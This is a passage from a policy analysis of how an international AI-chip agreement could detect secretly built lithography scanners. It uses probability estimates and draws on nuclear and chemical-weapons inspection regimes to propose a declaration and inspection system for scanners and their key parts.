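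False alarms also accumulate over time. If the inspectorate repeated the first search every year and the results were independent, it would flag about 40% of the innocent laboratories, or 200, at least once in a decade. Their staff might have to answer questions about telescope mirrors. A stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of innocent laboratories would cut the yearly total to five, but it would also miss more guilty ones.

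Better software would help with the volume of records. *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, two American non-profit organisations, applied machine learning to public data to expose nuclear smuggling. But a model looking for secret scanners would have few past cases to learn from besides Shenzhen, far fewer than the many available for centrifuge purchases.

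Analysts can rule out some false alarms with less effort if they know the basics of the technology. A laboratory that announces a "domestic lithography machine" may have built one that draws patterns with an electron beam. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that such a machine has to cover the wafer point by point, which suits mask making and research but is far too slow for making AI chips in volume.

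### What silence is worth

In the invented examples, finding nothing had a likelihood ratio of 0.91 for EUV mirror orders and 0.8 for Chinese open records. Multiplying these by 0.95 for a clean teardown gives 0.69. An analyst who started with a 10% probability that a programme exists, and found nothing in all three searches, should still put it at about 7%. Even that may be too low, because a careful programme would buy at home and keep its contracts off public websites, so the three searches would tend to fail together.

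Lowering the probability of a programme from 10% to 1% would take a combined ratio of 0.09, which means the searches would need a 91% chance of finding a programme if there was one. No published evidence suggests that purchase monitoring, satellite images and open records come close to that for EUV, and they do worse for immersion DUV.

The Shenzhen prototype shows that a lack of public reports does not mean there is no machine. The builders had already finished the EUV prototype by summer 2025, but the news did not come out until December. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) then reported that a prominent China watcher called it a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

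The cases that come to light are also an unrepresentative sample. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips smugglers bring into China, relies mainly on indictments and journalism for its evidence about chips rerouted from other countries. Those sources cover smugglers whom a prosecutor or reporter caught.

### Estimates of hidden computing power

Researchers have mostly estimated how much AI hardware a state could hide by counting existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They think much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving about a million untraced. That gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it depends on knowing how many chips the world has made. Chips made with an undeclared scanner would be missing from both the production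 and traced totals, so the limit would not account for them.

The most detailed attempt to model a covert project accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips together. Timewell (2026) reports that the scenario came out on 9 July 2026 and that its makers were still correcting it in late September. A reader in the discussion under AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes a passage from the scenario's supplement about a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that, if both governments acted competently, the effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence (80% confidence interval). The median is equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A reply there says that this figure does not yet allow for detection, and the project admits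 that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, reports the project's calculation that a secret programme with a hidden share of 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. He also calls control over the supply of new chips "easy", because few companies design them, few factories make them, and auditors could sit in those factories.

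An undeclared scanner would break that assumption. Suppose one hidden EUV machine made 300,000 processors a year, each only as powerful as an H100. In five years it would double the median hidden stock of 1.5 million. AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenth of the computing power would make AI's self-improvement six times slower. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, doubling the hidden stock would make self-improvement about 1.7 times faster, so what would have taken a decade would take less than six years. Newer processors would shorten that time further.

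A model of hidden chip production also needs a detection rate, and the nuclear cases allow a crude estimate. The seven programmes and plants in the earlier table lasted a total of about 66 years before someone publicly identified them, or roughly one detection per ten years of secrecy. The next table assumes that a programme takes five years to build a production scanner and then makes 300,000 processors a year. It counts a year's output only if the programme goes undetected through that year, and it stops after ten years.

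| Chance of detection each year | Still secret when production starts | Still secret after ten years | Average number of processors made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the nuclear rate) | 59% | 35% | 650,000 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 260,000 |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 100,000 |

Tripling the rate of detection cuts average output by more than a factor of six, because more programmes end before their first wafer. The nuclear detection rate may be too high, since the table of cases leaves out programmes that nobody found, or too low for a project with thousands of engineers. Still, the calculation suggests that an agreement gains more from catching a programme while it builds the scanner than from catching it later.

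### What the proposals cover

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement track chips and address scanners only indirectly. Baker sketches a system of chip accounts, modelled on nuclear material accounts, with three tasks: detecting chips sent to undeclared places, undeclared places that host chips, and tampering with chips at known sites. A hidden scanner would be a problem for the first task, because its chips would go straight from an unknown source to an unknown data centre without entering the accounts.

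Scher and Thiergart want to locate every AI chip once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fabs, and then keep watching it. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. A state that builds its own scanners widens that supply chain where inspectors may not be looking. Scher and Thiergart also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which they consider useful for checking claims about both chip production and AI models. These methods would work on a secret scanner project too.

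The 2024 survey of verification methods that suggested infrared imaging also includes inspections of chip factories to measure their output, and customs analysis to follow critical hardware and raw materials. These methods would help with a known fab or an imported part, but they would not find a domestic machine in an unreported building.

A 2025 proposal for layered verification has the same strengths and gaps. Three of its six layers put checks in or around AI chips, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Only the layers that depend on people could reveal an undeclared scanner.

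The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence comes closest to covering an undeclared, domestically built scanner, because it combines monitoring of chip production with challenge inspections, which let one party ask inspectors to visit a suspect site in another. This right would apply no matter who had built the machines inside. But the requesting party would need a reason to suspect the building, and a scanner under construction makes no chips to monitor. To catch it at that stage, an agreement would also have to require parties to report the workshops where scanners are built.

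### How inspectors get into undeclared places

Nuclear inspectors have had that power since the late 1990s. According to Baker, the failure to catch Iraq's secret programme persuaded governments to strengthen the system. They did so through the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state signs with the IAEA on top of its basic safeguards agreement. About 140 states have one in force.

The protocol widens what a state has to declare. The state must report uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make listed equipment such as centrifuge rotors. It must also report exports of such equipment, and confirm imports if the agency asks.

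Inspectors can then ask for complementary access under the protocol, to check that a declaration is complete or to resolve an inconsistency. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. If they have a question about a place, they must usually let the state answer it before requesting access. The state may limit what they see to protect commercial secrets, but it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means.

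Baker finds that visiting suspect sites is politically much easier under the protocol than under the older agreements, and that the protocol, the strongest version of nuclear safeguards, has had no known major failure. This record is encouraging but limited, because it includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state may not refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority. The state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they can watch the exits until then. Once inside, they may find equipment covered and computers switched off, or be allowed into only a random sample of rooms that they select.

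No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments apparently preferred to ask questions privately, perhaps because a mistaken public accusation would have been embarrassing. For scanners, this is a reason to let inspectors act on their own initiative and to keep challenge inspections for rare cases.

### An equivalent for scanners

An agreement on scanners could borrow from both systems. Each state would first declare every scanner on its territory, whoever made it, along with any prototype that can print a full field. It would also list the workshops that make projection mirrors and lenses, high-power EUV drive lasers and wafer stages of scanner quality. Like the protocol's rule on centrifuge rotors, this would make a secret mirror workshop a violation years before anyone finished a machine, so inspectors who found the workshop would not have to prove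 that a scanner existed.

Suppliers would report sales of these parts and any enquiries they had refused. Foreign suppliers such as Zeiss could report directly to the inspectorate, but Chinese suppliers would presumably report through their government, which could falsify the reports. To go undetected, a false report would have to match the others. For example, if a workshop reports buying 60 mirror blanks and delivering 20 mirrors, the inspectors can ask to see the other 40, broken or not.

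Inspectors could visit any declared fab, workshop or research machine at 24 hours' notice, and would choose some sites at random so that a visit did not imply an accusation. For an undeclared site, they would first question the state, then ask for access within a few days if the answer did not satisfy them. Another government could also request a visit to an undeclared site if it gave the inspectorate its evidence.

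A delay of a few days before entry would be short enough to catch a scanner, provided that inspectors could watch the gates from the moment they arrived. Nobody could take apart a 180-tonne EUV machine and drive it away unnoticed in 108 hours, but a bench light source or a crate of mirrors could leave in a van on the first night. Since a scanner leaves no radioactive dust behind, the agreement would need to guard against removals between request and entry more carefully than the nuclear system does.

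Protecting trade secrets requires specific limits on what inspectors may see. To check a declared scanner, they would need to see its serial number, its position on the floor and the sealed counter on its light source, but not the recipe, the masks or the fab's customer names. The owner could therefore cover the screens. In a workshop that claims to make telescope mirrors, measuring the size and curvature of a few randomly chosen blanks would usually be enough. States could also reject individual inspectors, as they can under the nuclear inspection system, so China could turn down a former ASML employee.

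### Refusals, false accusations and leaks

A guilty state may refuse an inspection. North Korea did so in 1993, and Iran, which had been applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily, stopped in February 2021. A refusal is still evidence, and its strength depends on the agreement. Suppose guilty states refuse 90% of requests and innocent ones refuse 30% out of pride or caution. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and an analyst who had reached 56% would raise the estimate to 79%. If the agreement treats refusal as a violation, so that innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, the ratio is 18 and the estimate rises to 96%.

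Governments would also want a way to monitor without permission. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally. The same agencies could look for scanners, although their evidence would be hard to show in public.

Accusers could also misuse inspections. A government might demand a visit to slow down a competitor's new fab or to learn how far along it is. Under the chemical convention, the council can block a frivolous request and consider making the accuser pay for an abusive one. An agreement could also limit each government to a few requests a year. A sensible limit depends on the false-alarm rate. If 22% of the laboratories on the final list are guilty, inspectors will find nothing at nearly four sites out of five, even when everyone acts in good faith. The agreement should therefore state in advance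 that finding nothing is a normal result.

An inspection that finds nothing also helps the accused. If inspectors would find a hidden machine at a guilty site 80% of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. That lowers the analyst's estimate of guilt from 56% to 20%, which purchase monitoring could not do.

Leaks are the hardest objection to answer, because lithography secrets have a commercial value that most nuclear secrets lack. An inspector could memorise how a Chinese builder holds a mirror in place, or what the inside of an ASML machine looks like, and sell that information. States have accepted comparable risks before. Baker points out that nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But they accepted these measures gradually. The two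 powers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones, and every strong nuclear verification system replaced a weaker one. An agreement on scanners could likewise start with a registry and random visits to declared fabs, then add visits to undeclared sites once inspectors had shown they could keep secrets.

### Enough risk to deter

Inspectors can deter a state from building a hidden scanner without being certain of finding it. Suppose a state gains G if its secret programme succeeds, loses L if others catch it, and faces a probability p of being caught. On average, the state gains from cheating only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so any p above G / (G + L) should deter it. If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from success, a risk above 20% should be enough.

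If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, the rate for nuclear programmes, a programme that needs five years to build its scanner has a 41% chance of being exposed before it makes its first wafer. That would deter any state that expected to lose, if exposed, at least about one and a half times what it hoped to gain, so even today's mediocre detection methods might be worth having.

False accusations weaken deterrence, because a state that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. In the example where the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating, if an honest state also had a 10% chance of suffering that loss, the risk of being caught needed to deter a cheater would rise from 20% to 28%.

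The argument is weakest when a government has the most to gain from cheating. A government that expected advanced AI to decide its security for a generation might put G far above any sanction. Deterrence also depends on what each side believes about the other. Baker warns that weak verification makes cheating less risky, gives states a reason to cheat first in case their rivals already are, and makes it less likely that anyone will stop them in time.

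Detection also counts toward p in the formula only if other governments believe it. An intelligence service may learn of a scanner but be unable to reveal how. If services would discover 41% of programmes before the first wafer but could convince other governments in only half of those cases, the effective risk would be about 20%, barely enough in the example. The right to visit a suspect site would raise that risk, because inspectors could confirm the finding publicly without exposing the agent who made it.
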